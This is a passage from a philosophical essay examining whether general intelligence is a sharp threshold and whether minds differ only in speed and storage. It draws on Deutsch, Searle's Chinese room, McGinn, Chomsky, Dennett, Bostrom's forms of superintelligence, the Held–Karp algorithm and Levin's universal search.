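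Deutsch may be right about the cat, but he could say this about almost anything an animal does. His appeal to the next wolf doesn't help much, since he also says that he himself is a computer program, and a program that starts in the same state with the same input will do the same thing again unless it uses chance. His example of a dog stuck in a bush seems closer to a prediction. He says the dog can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of making matters temporarily worse in order to escape. But he adds that an animal's genes could easily supply a program for doing this if its ancestors had often needed one, so a dog that backed out of the bush would not count against his view.

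Deutsch accepts a more definite sign of general intelligence in machines. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates the conversation to 24 September 2025. Deutsch argues that thinking consists mainly in choosing one's motivations, so we recognise a general intelligence by the story of how it came to its problems. A machine that passed this test would be well past any threshold. The test is little help in judging a cat, which couldn't tell its story even if it had one.

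### A threshold or a scale

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI risk, argues on other grounds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He cites Turing completeness as evidence that some important capabilities work this way, because a system that just misses it cannot do what every Turing-complete system can. He also argues that there may be only one way to be generally capable, citing probability theory, where a few simple requirements on good reasoning leave only one set of rules.

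Ruthenis then argues that humans have this capability. We can model any mathematical object, and we can treat a complicated system as a single new object, as when we think of many traders as a market or a long sequence of chess moves as a strategy. This greatly reduces the load on working memory. If mathematics can describe everything in the world, humans can comprehend any system, and any remaining limits are quantitative. He adds that any agent needs to be able to model anything, because its world is too big to fit in its mind and it never knows what the next level of description will be like.

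The two analogies show that a capability can be binary, but not that this one is. The point about markets and strategies is the most valuable part of the argument, because it describes a way to understand a system without following every step. But this helps only when someone finds the right simplification, and Ruthenis doesn't prove that humans always can. An agent also doesn't need the ability to model everything in order to survive, since mice survive in a world too complex for them to understand.

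Ruthenis also accepts that general minds differ in computing power, working memory, how often they use their general reasoning, how much instinct overrides it, and how skillfully they direct it. Computing power and working memory fit the speed-and-storage claim, and skill is content. But a built-in tendency to let instinct override reasoning is part of a mind's structure. So even if generality is all-or-nothing, a redesign could improve a general mind in ways other than speed or storage.

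Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the binary view in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that generality "admits of degrees". Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not play any other board game. The methods behind AlphaGo, which mastered Go, also produced record-breaking chess and excelled at Atari video games, though they could not fetch milk from the shop. Humans can learn stranger and more complicated things than the mazes mice can learn, and can combine what they learn more effectively. Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that human intelligence is universal, because people can't learn to play chess as well as the best machines within the game's time limits.

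The chess example is about time limits, so it counts only against the practical version, not the reach version. The other comparisons are also weaker evidence against a threshold than they seem. Deutsch can agree that mice are more general than flies and AlphaGo more general than Deep Blue, since his jumps happen to systems that have been improving gradually. For example, people could write larger numbers by adding symbols to their number systems long before anyone thought of positional digits. Refuting him would require finding differences in reach among minds already past the supposed threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no mature formal theory of generality, which makes it hard for either side to say where a threshold would be.

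### If humans are not at the top

The reach version requires that a flexible learner with unlimited time and storage could understand every explanation that any other mind could understand under the same conditions. A threshold of the kind Deutsch describes would guarantee this, because all minds past it could understand the same explanations. Suppose instead that reach comes in degrees, and that humans could understand much more than mice but less than an alien. Some explanations that the alien could understand would then be beyond humans, however much time and storage they had. If at least some of those explanations are important, all three versions of the speed-and-storage claim would fail.

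Another possibility is that reach comes in degrees and humans are at the top. The claim would then be true of humans and false of any flexible learner below them. This would be a remarkable coincidence unless something about the human level prevents further progress, which would need a separate argument.

The degrees of generality might also be differences in how much time and memory learning takes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises each route she needs, while Beth studies a map. Beth spends longer planning a trip, but she can get to places she has never visited and find a way round heavy traffic. If the town has 30 places worth visiting, there are 435 pairs of places, and Alice may need a separate route for each pair. Given enough time and memory, she could learn them all and get everywhere that Beth can. Beth's way of learning is more general, but in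 this example its advantage is that it takes less time and memory to learn the town, which could undermine the cost and practical versions but not the reach version.

Alice could also buy a map. If she can learn to use it, she and Beth differed only in content, which doesn't count against the speed-and-storage claim. Degrees of generality are therefore compatible with the claim as long as a flexible learner can move from one degree to the next by learning. They refute the reach version only if a mind's structure limits the degree it can reach and some other mind can exceed that limit.

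## Ideas that a mind might be unable to understand

Some philosophers think that the structure of the human mind prevents people from understanding certain true theories. Other critics of the reach version object that a human who emulated an alien mind with pencil and paper would not understand anything the alien understood just by doing so. Both objections depend on what it takes to understand a theory.

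### What understanding lets a person do

A person who understands a theory can predict what will happen, explain why, extend the theory to new cases and correct mistakes. Anyone with a printed table of eclipses can predict the next one, but someone who knows how the Sun, Earth and Moon move can also explain why eclipses do not happen every month, work out when a moon of Jupiter will cast its shadow on the planet, and spot a misprint that puts a solar eclipse at full moon. These abilities come in degrees, and a person may have some without the others.

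None of the four tests requires a feeling of insight. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish having an accurate theory from having an intuitive grasp of it. Physicists can calculate the behaviour of a particle that is in two places at once, though nobody can picture this. Conversely, a student can grasp Ptolemy's astronomy perfectly, although it wrongly puts the Earth at the centre. Vlerick and Boudry still require a theory to be a connected network of ideas that bears on the facts. Someone who copies an equation from a blackboard without knowing what the letters stand for has no such network and would fail all four tests.

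### The clerk and the Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to send back. Unknown to him, the people outside are giving him stories and questions about them, and he is returning answers. One such story might be about a man who gets a burnt hamburger in a restaurant and storms out without paying. Most readers would say that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story leaves this out. Searle's rules let him answer as well as a native speaker would, but he doesn't know that the story is about a restaurant.

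Searle concluded from his Chinese room thought experiment that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. Some of Egan's readers use the thought experiment to argue a narrower point, that a human who spent billions of years emulating a superior mind step by step would, like Searle in the room, understand none of it.

The tests above support the view that a clerk can emulate a mind without understanding its ideas. Suppose the emulated alien has a theory of the weather on its planet, and a friend asks the clerk, in English, whether it will rain there tomorrow. The clerk can carry out the alien's reasoning and produce the correct answer in alien script, but can't read it. The clerk also can't explain the forecast, apply the theory to the Earth, or notice an error in the theory.

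The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes two earlier examples that make the same point. Turing wrote a chess program that a person could carry out on paper without knowing how to play chess, or even that the symbols were moves. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours doing small calculations and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. A long chain of clerks emulating an alien would be in much the same position.

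The usual answer to Searle, known as the systems reply, is that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but he is only part of a larger system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system does understand it. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He argued that he would then contain the entire system but still not understand Chinese.

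Several philosophers think this answer fails. David Cole and Ned Block argue that a man who memorised everything would be more like two people sharing one head. Cole suggests asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not reflect Searle's memories or beliefs. If anyone understands the questions, it is a different person created by the running program.

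This is a plausible answer to Searle, but it does not support Egan's claim that *we* could come to grips with whatever the aliens had to say. If Cole is right, a human who emulates an alien has produced a second mind, and that mind understands the alien's ideas. If Searle is right, there is no understanding in the notebooks. The human still does not understand the alien's ideas in either case, so the objection to Egan does not depend on whether machines can think.

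A defender could say that "we" should include the notebook. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe a man called Otto, who has lost much of his memory and relies on a notebook, and many people would agree that Otto knows what he has written in it. But Otto can read his notebook and use what he finds for his own purposes, together with everything else he knows. The clerk can't do this with the alien's thoughts.

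The Chinese room therefore shows that emulation is not enough for understanding, but it does not show that the clerk could never understand. Searle's operator only follows the rules, but a curious clerk could also look for patterns in the notebooks. The clerk might learn the alien's language from them and then ask the emulated alien for lessons. Egan's own example also involves lessons, with aliens telling us things that we try to follow. It is still undecided whether some lessons would fail no matter how long they went on.

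### Problems and mysteries

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), thinks some minds are unable to understand certain ideas. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. He presumes that monkeys are closed to the concept of an electron.

McGinn also describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, as the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought human minds do. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, because atoms are too small to perceive. It could notice that ice melts and salt dissolves, and wonder why, but it could never understand the explanation, even though the explanation is ordinary physics.

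McGinn thinks we are in this position with consciousness. Some property of the brain must explain how it produces experience, but introspection shows us the experience but not its connection with the brain. He also argues that if we understood how brains in general produce experiences, we would understand how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, and would then know what that experience is like. He thinks only a creature that has had the experience can know that.

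The bat argument is a weaker objection to the reach version than it seems. A scientist who was born blind can learn optics and the physiology of the eye, predict which lights other people will call red, explain colour blindness and correct mistakes in a textbook. She passes every test of understanding the theory of colour vision. She may still not know what red looks like, but she would need working eyes to learn that, rather than a better theory. The bat argument describes closure to an explanation only if a complete explanation of consciousness must tell its reader what every experience is like, and McGinn's opponents need not accept that.

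Vlerick and Boudry object more generally that McGinn mostly describes bafflement, in which the head spins and no explanation suggests itself. This might show that nobody will ever find the true theory of consciousness intuitive, but not that scientists will never have the theory, since they already use quantum mechanics without finding it intuitive. That seems right, but it does not answer another of McGinn's points. Human minds must work by some principles, and anyone who says that those principles are good enough for every problem is making a substantial claim that needs support.

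McGinn takes the idea partly from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who divides questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, considers it a truism that such mysteries exist for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects the genes behind our mental abilities to limit those abilities too. No amount of training will teach a rat to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, because the rat lacks the concept. Likewise, a differently built intelligence might find our mysteries simple.

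Chomsky also replies directly to Deutsch, who thinks progress in finding better explanations can go on without end. Chomsky answers that "infinite is of course not the same as limitless". English contains infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but most real numbers are not among them. In the same way, humans might go on finding new explanations forever and never find certain others.

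Chomsky is right that endless progress would not prove that a mind can understand everything. His truism is less certain, because a fixed endowment doesn't always leave room for a better one. For example, Turing's universal machine has a fixed table, yet it can compute anything that any other Turing machine can. The example of English also partly counts against Chomsky, since a person who speaks only English can learn Greek. It is an open question whether human concept-forming is more like the grammar of one language or the ability to learn new ones.

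Rees illustrates the same possibility by comparing people with apes. According to HuffPost's *Will We Ever Figure It Out?*, he told an audience at Google's headquarters that chimpanzees can't even appreciate the issues in quantum mechanics, much less solve them. A writer in the New Statesman (2010) makes the same comparison using Einstein's ideas, and expects the limits of the human brain to show first in the study of very complex systems, above all the brain itself. The writer adds that computers would help because they may make discoveries by brute force instead of insight. If that happened, people would have the results but lack some of the abilities that come with understanding them.

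An idea is closed to a mind in this sense only if the limit lies in the mind rather than in the world. For example, we can't see the most distant galaxies because their light has not had time to reach us, but an alien in our position could not see them either. Rees, in *What are the limits of human understanding*, accepts that reasoning can sometimes take us beyond what we can observe. His comparison with apes is about reasoning itself, so it does bear on the claim that some ideas are beyond a mind's reach.

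### Concepts that a brain was not born with

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of a book of McGinn's essays, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) agrees that there may be things humans will never understand. But he thinks McGinn reached his conclusion about consciousness without considering how people extend what their brains can do. No human brain can grasp long division unaided, let alone calculus, but people manage both by moving much of the work onto paper and blackboards. Dennett counts language as the first and greatest of these technologies, because it lets people acquire concepts that their brains did not contain at birth.

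Dennett also finds a tension in Chomsky's position. Chomsky has praised the human ability to parse, and so presumably understand, infinitely many sentences. If people can understand every sentence, Dennett asks, why not the sentences that express the solution to the problem of free will? But people can parse a sentence without understanding it. A newcomer to mathematics can parse "every compact Hausdorff space is normal" without knowing what it means. The newcomer can, however, look up each term, then the terms in its definition, until only familiar words remain. Dennett's question is a good one wherever such a chain of definitions exists, but Chomsky could reply that for some ideas no chain leads back to anything a human already understands.

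Chains of definitions work because of chunking, which means treating a group of items as a single unit. People do this when they think of many traders as a market. A person who can keep only four items in mind at a time can still combine four items into one concept, then combine four of those concepts into another, and so on. A concept at the tenth level would stand for 4^10, or more than a million, basic items.

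Chunking works only if an idea can be divided into pieces that make sense separately. Suppose an alien theory has fifty parts, and no part makes sense until the learner has taken in the other forty-nine. A person who can keep four items in mind could not learn the theory one group at a time, because no group would make sense on its own. Writing all fifty parts on a page would not combine them in the person's mind. Nobody knows whether any important theory has this structure. Textbooks are not a fair sample, because they contain only theories that humans were able to learn.

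Dennett is also unconvinced by the comparison with monkeys. A monkey can't understand an answer about electrons, but it can't understand the question either, and it isn't baffled. We do understand questions about consciousness. Dennett challenges McGinn to find a real creature that definitely understands some question but definitely can't understand its answer. McGinn's perceiving-and-copying mind would qualify, but it is imaginary. McGinn also mentions children, who can often appreciate a problem before they can solve it, but children grow up, so they are not a case of permanent closure.

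If apes are not flexible learners, as Deutsch's account implies, Rees's comparison with apes is not evidence about the limits of flexible learners. But it still shows that a mind can be unable to understand a theory without having any sign of that inability, so our failure to notice a gap in what we can understand is poor evidence that there isn't one.

People who struggle with a subject are a better test, because they are flexible learners by anyone's standard. Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults had trouble with tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they too could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, apart from people with brain damage. He compared them to members of a culture that thinks in terms of pride, manliness and fear instead of logic, who would have to learn much more than a new language before they could study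 physics. On this account, they lack knowledge and ways of thinking that they could learn. That may be true of many of the people in the survey, but the reach version is about what they could learn with unlimited time and good teaching, and neither Deutsch nor Patel had evidence of that.

### Sufficient size and sufficient design

Yudkowsky briefly denies the reach version in *Complex Novelty*, but he states his position more than he argues for it. He writes that, "as best I can grasp the Law", some insights are impossible to understand without a brain "of sufficient size and sufficient design". He adds that humans are not at the maximum and that he doubts there is one, but he calls this a deep topic and leaves it for another time.

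Yudkowsky compares getting a larger or better-designed brain to ordinary learning, in which some insights are out of reach until one has had certain others. He calls it "a still higher octave of the same phenomenon". He would also bet against anyone training a chimpanzee to solve a Rubik's Cube, let alone to understand an idea such as parity. But a person who lacks an earlier insight can learn it, which isn't true of a brain design. The comparison also assumes that some insights require a certain brain design, which Egan disputes.

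The essay's mathematical argument concerns a different question, whether a mind would ever run out of deep insights to find. It uses the Busy Beaver function. BB(N) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with N states can take before it stops, if it starts on a blank tape and uses only two symbols, blank and 1. Machines that never stop do not count. For N = 2, these rules give the longest run:

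- In state A on a blank square, print 1, move right and enter state B.
- In state A on a 1, move left and enter state B.
- In state B on a blank square, print 1, move left and enter state A.
- In state B on a 1, stop.

Starting in state A, this machine prints four 1s and stops on its sixth step, so BB(2) is 6. Yudkowsky lists BB(1) = 1, BB(3) = 21 and BB(4) = 107. When he wrote in 2008, mathematicians believed that BB(5) was 47,176,870, and they have since proved it. There are 24^10, or about 63 trillion, ways to fill in the table of a five-state machine, and the proof had to show that each one gives a machine that either stops within 47,176,870 steps or never stops. For BB(6), Yudkowsky could give only a lower bound of about 2.5 × 10^2879.

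No single program can compute BB(N) for every N. If one could, anyone could find out whether an N-state machine ever stops by computing BB(N) and running the machine for that many steps. A machine still running after that would run forever. The same method would cover a machine that starts with input on its tape, because one can build a larger machine that first writes the input and then behaves like the original. The program would therefore make it possible to determine whether any machine stops on any input, and Turing's work implies that no program can do this. For any particular N, some program does print the right value, because BB(N) is just a number. For example, a program that prints "107" gives BB(4) correctly.

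The function also grows faster than any formula that a program could evaluate. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest that each new record-holder behaves in a new and interesting way. A person with unlimited time could run all the N-state machines side by side and would eventually see the record-holder stop, since it runs for a finite number of steps. But the person could never be certain that no slower machine would stop later. He thinks that, with unlimited time, there is something like an endless series of insights that can be learned but can't be reduced to earlier ones or to any summary.

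He calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and warns that such arguments support endless deep insights "only by loose analogies". His caution is justified, because the mathematics rules out a single program that finds every record-holder but does not show that studying each one would yield a deep insight. A machine might run for an enormous time because of a messy accident in its rules that doesn't help us understand anything else.

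Even if every record-holder did contain a deep insight, the argument would not support Yudkowsky's claim about brains, because it puts the same limit on every mind that is a computation. The observer in his example is also an ordinary person with unlimited time who eventually sees every record-holder, which fits the reach version quite well.

A related result suggests that size does matter to some extent. A program that receives no outside information and never states a wrong value of BB can state only finitely many values. If it could state infinitely many, one could find BB(N) for any N by waiting for the program to state BB(M) for some larger M, running all the N-state machines for BB(M) steps and seeing which stopped last. That would be a general method for computing BB, which is impossible. Longer programs can state more values because they can have more of the answers built in, or more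 assumptions from which to derive them. An alien might therefore know BB(1,000) even if an isolated human could never work it out.

Most of this advantage is information, though, and the alien could share it. A human could read the alien's assumptions and check each step from them to the value of BB(1,000), but might have no independent way to tell whether the assumptions were true. Having to trust the alien about them would weaken the human's knowledge, but it doesn't seem like a failure to understand.

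### A proof that nobody can hold in mind

Very long proofs are a harder case. One example is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians proved it using a computer, which checked more cases than anyone could comfortably do by hand.

A reader who checks one line a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 57 years to check a proof of ten million lines in which each line follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. She would then have as good a reason to believe the theorem as the proof can give. But she would have long forgotten most of the proof, and might be unable to explain why the theorem is true except by referring back to it.

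Her notebooks give her some of the abilities that make up understanding. She can use the theorem to predict that no one will find a counterexample. If she has noted which earlier lines each line depends on, she can follow those references to trace the consequences of a mistake on line 40,000. But she may not be able to repair the mistake, or tell whether a similar theorem holds in another setting, because both usually require some idea of how the proof works as a whole. Someone who can't repair or extend a proof lacks more than a feeling, so I think she is missing more than Vlerick and Boudry might say, which is that she has the true theory and lacks only an intuitive grasp of it.

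Whether this is a limit of storage depends on the proof. It may break into a few hundred lemmas, each of which she could learn as a unit. In that case she needs more time and better notes, and the reach version allows her both. Or the theorem may hold only because ten million separate cases all work out. An alien with a vast memory could survey all the cases at once, but it would have no deeper explanation than she has.

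The proof counts against the reach version only if it has a unifying idea that some other mind can form and she can't. She would find it hard to tell such a proof from one with no unifying idea, because in both cases she would see ten million correct steps and no reason for them. Her failure to find a simpler proof would not show that none existed.

A thought experiment can separate storage from structure by enlarging her working memory until she can hold the entire proof in mind, without changing how she forms concepts. Defenders of the reach version can assume this enlargement because their version grants unlimited storage, including working memory. If she then saw why the theorem was true, only a lack of storage had been limiting her. If she still saw only a very long list, while an alien with the same memory saw the reason at once, the difference between them would be structural.

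## Quality of thought: when a better method beats more speed

The speed-and-storage claim leaves no room for one kind of improvement that Nick Bostrom considers possible and important. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he describes three forms that a mind far beyond the human level could take:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but faster by several orders of magnitude.
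- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any current system across many very general domains.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in quality.

An emulated human brain that ran ten thousand times faster than the original would be a speed superintelligence. Bostrom estimates that it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To illustrate collective superintelligence, he imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in every 10 billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there at the same time.

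Defenders of the speed-and-storage claim can accept both examples, because the emulated brain and MegaEarth both perform more operations per second, and MegaEarth also has more memory. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, points out that extra people help only when they can divide the work, and that they lose some time communicating. It concludes that a single fast mind could do at least as well as a comparable group at anything.

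The disagreement is about quality, a concept Bostrom admits is murky because nobody has met a mind above the human range. He explains it partly through people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes but are otherwise normal. This suggests that hearing music takes dedicated circuitry as well as general processing power. There may also be talents that no human has, and Bostrom thinks a mind with them could accomplish far more than we can, even if it had no more computing power than a human brain.

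One question in the reading group's discussion, under *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, is whether quality of thought differs from speed at all. A human can carry out the steps of any Turing machine, very slowly, so a quality superintelligence might just be radically faster. But speed here means the number of operations performed in a given time, and a mind that needs fewer operations to solve a problem will finish sooner at the same speed.

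### What each form could do by itself

Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do by building other minds. All three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Humans have it too, if they ever build a superintelligence of any form. This gives little support to the speed-and-storage claim, because if humans solved a problem by building a mind with a better design, they would owe the solution to that design rather than to more speed or storage.

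Speed helps most with a long series of steps that must happen in order, while having more minds helps most with work that can be divided among them. Bostrom suggests that quality is "in some vague sense" the most capable of the three forms, because it could solve problems that are practically beyond the direct reach of the other two. He expects these problems to have many interdependent parts, and solutions whose steps can't be checked separately.

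Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce a novel as good as Marcel Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. This is better evidence about numbers than about speed, because a thousand hacks with a year each are not the same as one hack with a thousand years to revise. He also allows that a speed superintelligence might solve some problems that a loosely organised group could not. He is talking about what minds can do in practice, so he disputes the cost and practical versions of the claim but could accept the reach version.

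### A dog's mind at high speed

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a similar distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a human-equivalent mind that thinks faster "weakly superhuman", and thought that "strong superhumanity" would be profoundly different. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

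Most people would say that more time to think would not let a dog understand what humans can, and defenders of the speed-and-storage claim can agree. Their claim covers only flexible learners, and Deutsch, for one, thinks that animals run programs supplied by their genes and never create explanations. On his view, more time would only let the dog run the same programs more often.

That reply again depends on a sharp threshold. Vinge adds that if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it fast, "we might see something different". Defenders of the reply have to explain why rewiring would stop being so valuable once a mind reaches the human level.

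The thought experiment also doesn't separate the dog's design from its experience. A human who spent a thousand years alone in a garden might not discover much physics either. A fairer test would give the dog a thousand years of patient schooling. It would probably still fail, but we could then more confidently attribute the failure to its design.

### One scale or many

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that minds can't be ranked on a single scale, even though talk of minds above and below the human level suggests they can. To build such a scale, someone would have to list every type of task, weight each one, measure a mind's performance on all of them and combine the results into a score. One set of weights might give a mind a score of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, would give a very different score.

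Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that humans seem general mainly because we judge by tasks that suit us. We learn languages easily, but we are poor at abstract logic and cannot detect electrical fields in water. They expect AI systems to be "strange" intelligences, which greatly outperform humans at some tasks but, at others, make mistakes few humans would make. On their view, neither a high IQ test score nor one silly mistake is enough to prove whether a machine has broad abilities.

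If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, "vastly smarter in quality" has no exact meaning when each of two minds beats the other at something. Bostrom could avoid the problem by considering a mind that is better than humans at everything, which would rank higher however the abilities were weighted. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI systems are much more likely to have both strengths and weaknesses.

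Mixed abilities also complicate the speed-and-storage claim. If two minds differ only in that one is faster and has more storage, that one should be at least as good as the other at everything. If each is better at something, then either one is faster and the other has more storage, or they differ in some other way. They might differ in what they know, as a surgeon and a chess master do, so mixed abilities don't refute the claim. But they do show that we can't predict much about a mind's performance from its speed and storage unless we also know its methods.

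### The shortest route through thirty cities

Deutsch gave the travelling salesman problem as an example of one that limits on speed and memory would often stop people from solving. How severe those limits are depends on the method. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest route that visits 30 cities and returns to the start. The cities can be listed in 30!, or about 2.7 × 10^32, different orders. A computer that checks a billion orders a second would need about 8 × 10^15 years to try them all, roughly 600,000 times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster would still need 8 billion years. Counting each route only once, regardless of starting city or direction, would reduce the work by a factor of only 60.

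In 1962, Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much better method, which is usually named after Held and Karp. It uses the fact that the best way to finish a trip depends only on where the salesman is and which cities he has yet to visit. Suppose he started in Madrid, has been to Paris and Rome, and is now in Vienna. He could have visited Paris and Rome in either order, but the best way to finish is the same. He can discard the longer of the two beginnings and every complete route that starts with it.

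Let L(S, j) be the length of the shortest trip that starts at home, visits every city in a group S and ends at city j, which is one of the group. Let d(i, j) be the distance between cities i and j. The method then works as follows:

1. For each group that contains a single city j, L(S, j) is the distance from home to j.
2. For larger groups, consider each city i that could come just before j. Add d(i, j) to the shortest trip that covers the rest of the group and ends at i. The smallest of these sums is L(S, j).
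3. Continue from smaller groups to larger ones until the group contains all 29 cities other than home.
4. Add the distance home from each possible last city, and choose the smallest total.

For n cities, this method takes at most about n² · 2^n steps. For 30 cities, that is about 10^12 steps, which the same computer performs in about 16 minutes. A person using the method by hand, at one step a second without sleep, would need about 31,000 years. The computer would take 270 billion times as long as that person if it tried every order, even though it performs each step a billion times faster.

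Adding a thirty-first city multiplies the number of orders by 31 but only slightly more than doubles the work of the better method. As in the earlier diagram example, no fixed increase in speed can offset the growth in the number of orders.

The Held–Karp method also uses much more storage than trying every order, which requires recording only the current route and the best one so far. For 30 cities, the table of L values has about 7.8 billion entries. At five digits each, they would fill 78,000 notebooks that hold half a million symbols apiece. Storage alone does not explain the improvement, though a defender of the speed-and-storage claim might say it does. Someone trying every order would work no faster with 78,000 empty notebooks, because the extra storage helps only a person who knows what to write in it.

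### Learning a method and finding one

A better reply from defenders is that the Held–Karp method is learnable content. A student can learn it in an afternoon, and its discoverers had ordinary human brains. The example therefore shows that methods matter a great deal, but not that any flexible learner is permanently stuck with a bad one.

This is a good reply when somebody can teach the method. Otherwise the learner has to search for it. One mind may try promising ideas early because of its built-in organisation, while another spends centuries on bad ones. The second mind could perhaps learn a better way to search, but it would have to find that too. This chain of searches ends at the learning rule the mind was born with, and nothing the mind has learned can explain how good that rule is.

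Marvin Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, offers some support to both sides. He writes that "speed is what distinguishes intelligence", which sounds like the speed-and-storage claim, but he means speed at solving new and hard problems. By his estimate, birds took a trillion bird-years to evolve flight, while people needed only hundreds of person-years to work out how to fly. He lists the ingredients that he thinks make such fast progress possible:

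- subgoals, which break a hard problem into simpler ones
- descriptions based on parts and their relations
- symbols for causes, which help explain how things change
- memories of similar problems
- efficient allocation of scarce resources
- planning the work before filling in details
- self-awareness, which lets the problem-solver look after its own welfare.

Subgoals alone can greatly reduce the work of solving a problem. Suppose a puzzle takes twenty moves, with ten options at each move, so there are 10^20 possible sequences. A solver who knows what the position should look like after every five moves needs only four searches of 10^5 sequences each, or 400,000 sequences in total. That is 250 trillion times less work, with no increase in speed. The saving depends on choosing good subgoals, because reaching an intermediate position that doesn't lead to the solution wastes time.

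People can learn to plan and to look for subgoals, so some of Minsky's ingredients may be content. But he also guesses that humans have special brain machinery for representing objects, differences and causes, which would be structure. That machinery lets a mind concentrate on one part of a problem at a time. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible subsets. A mind that couldn't group some features into objects would hardly ever recognise the same thing twice, so it couldn't learn from experience.

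Minsky nevertheless expects aliens to have these ingredients too, because they are simple and seem to have no easily evolved alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the few thousand simplest Turing machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all performed the same counting operation. He inferred that any mind that develops by searching through simple processes will soon discover arithmetic.

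If the same is true of subgoals and causes, humans may already have the most valuable parts of a good design. But Minsky calls his arguments "very weak" and accepts that they may apply only to relatively early stages of mental evolution. Even if every intelligent species needs these parts, others might let a mind solve new problems even faster.

How much a better design could add also depends on how general intelligence works. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an exploratory forum post, contrasts one efficient method that works in nearly every domain with a collection of narrow methods and a procedure for selecting, combining or generating them. If human intelligence is such a collection, the built-in procedure for generating new methods is an obvious thing to improve. Bostrom suggests building in more of the narrow methods. Seeing feels effortless because dedicated circuits do most of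 the processing, but people have to write computer programs using slow, general reasoning. A mind with equally good circuits for programming would have a large advantage, though human programmers gain part of it through practice.

### Searching through every program

The reply that any learner can find a better method has a mathematical version. In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a universal search that uses fast programs nobody has discovered yet. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding two factors of 8,051 (83 and 97) or a route through 30 cities that is shorter than a given length. According to Marcus Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, the search runs all programs in parallel, gives shorter ones a larger share of the time, and checks what they print.

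Hutter also describes a simple variant, called SIMPLE, that Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proposed:

1. Put all possible programs in a numbered list.
2. Give every second step to program 1.
3. Give every second step of what remains to program 2, every second step of what then remains to program 3, and so on. The programs therefore take turns in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.
4. Check each answer that a program produces, and stop when one is correct.

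SIMPLE gives program k one step in every 2^k. If program k can solve the problem in t steps, including the time to check the answer, SIMPLE needs at most 2^k · t + 2^(k−1) steps. For example, if program 10 takes 1,000 steps, SIMPLE finishes within 1,024,512.

The factor 2^k depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. Every program is on the list, so SIMPLE is slower than any given method by at most a constant factor. In this sense, a learner with this one procedure can match any other mind on problems of this type, even if nobody teaches it anything.

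The constant is enormous, though. In Levin's version, it is 2^l for a program of l bits, so each extra bit doubles the time. For a program of 400 bits, it is 2.6 × 10^120, and a program for the Held–Karp method would probably be longer. The salesman with 30 cities would finish much sooner by trying every order than by waiting for a universal search to reach the better method.

A mind's structure can greatly change this constant by reordering the list. Suppose a useful program is number 20 on one mind's list and number 60 on another's. The factors are about 10^6 and 10^18, so at the same speed the first mind can solve the problem about a trillion times sooner. The second mind could search for a better ordering, but that search also takes time. Hutter notes that SIMPLE is at most a constant factor slower than a more refined search called SEARCH, because SEARCH is one of the programs on SIMPLE's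 list. That constant is also large, and he recommends using SEARCH in practice.

### Searching through proofs

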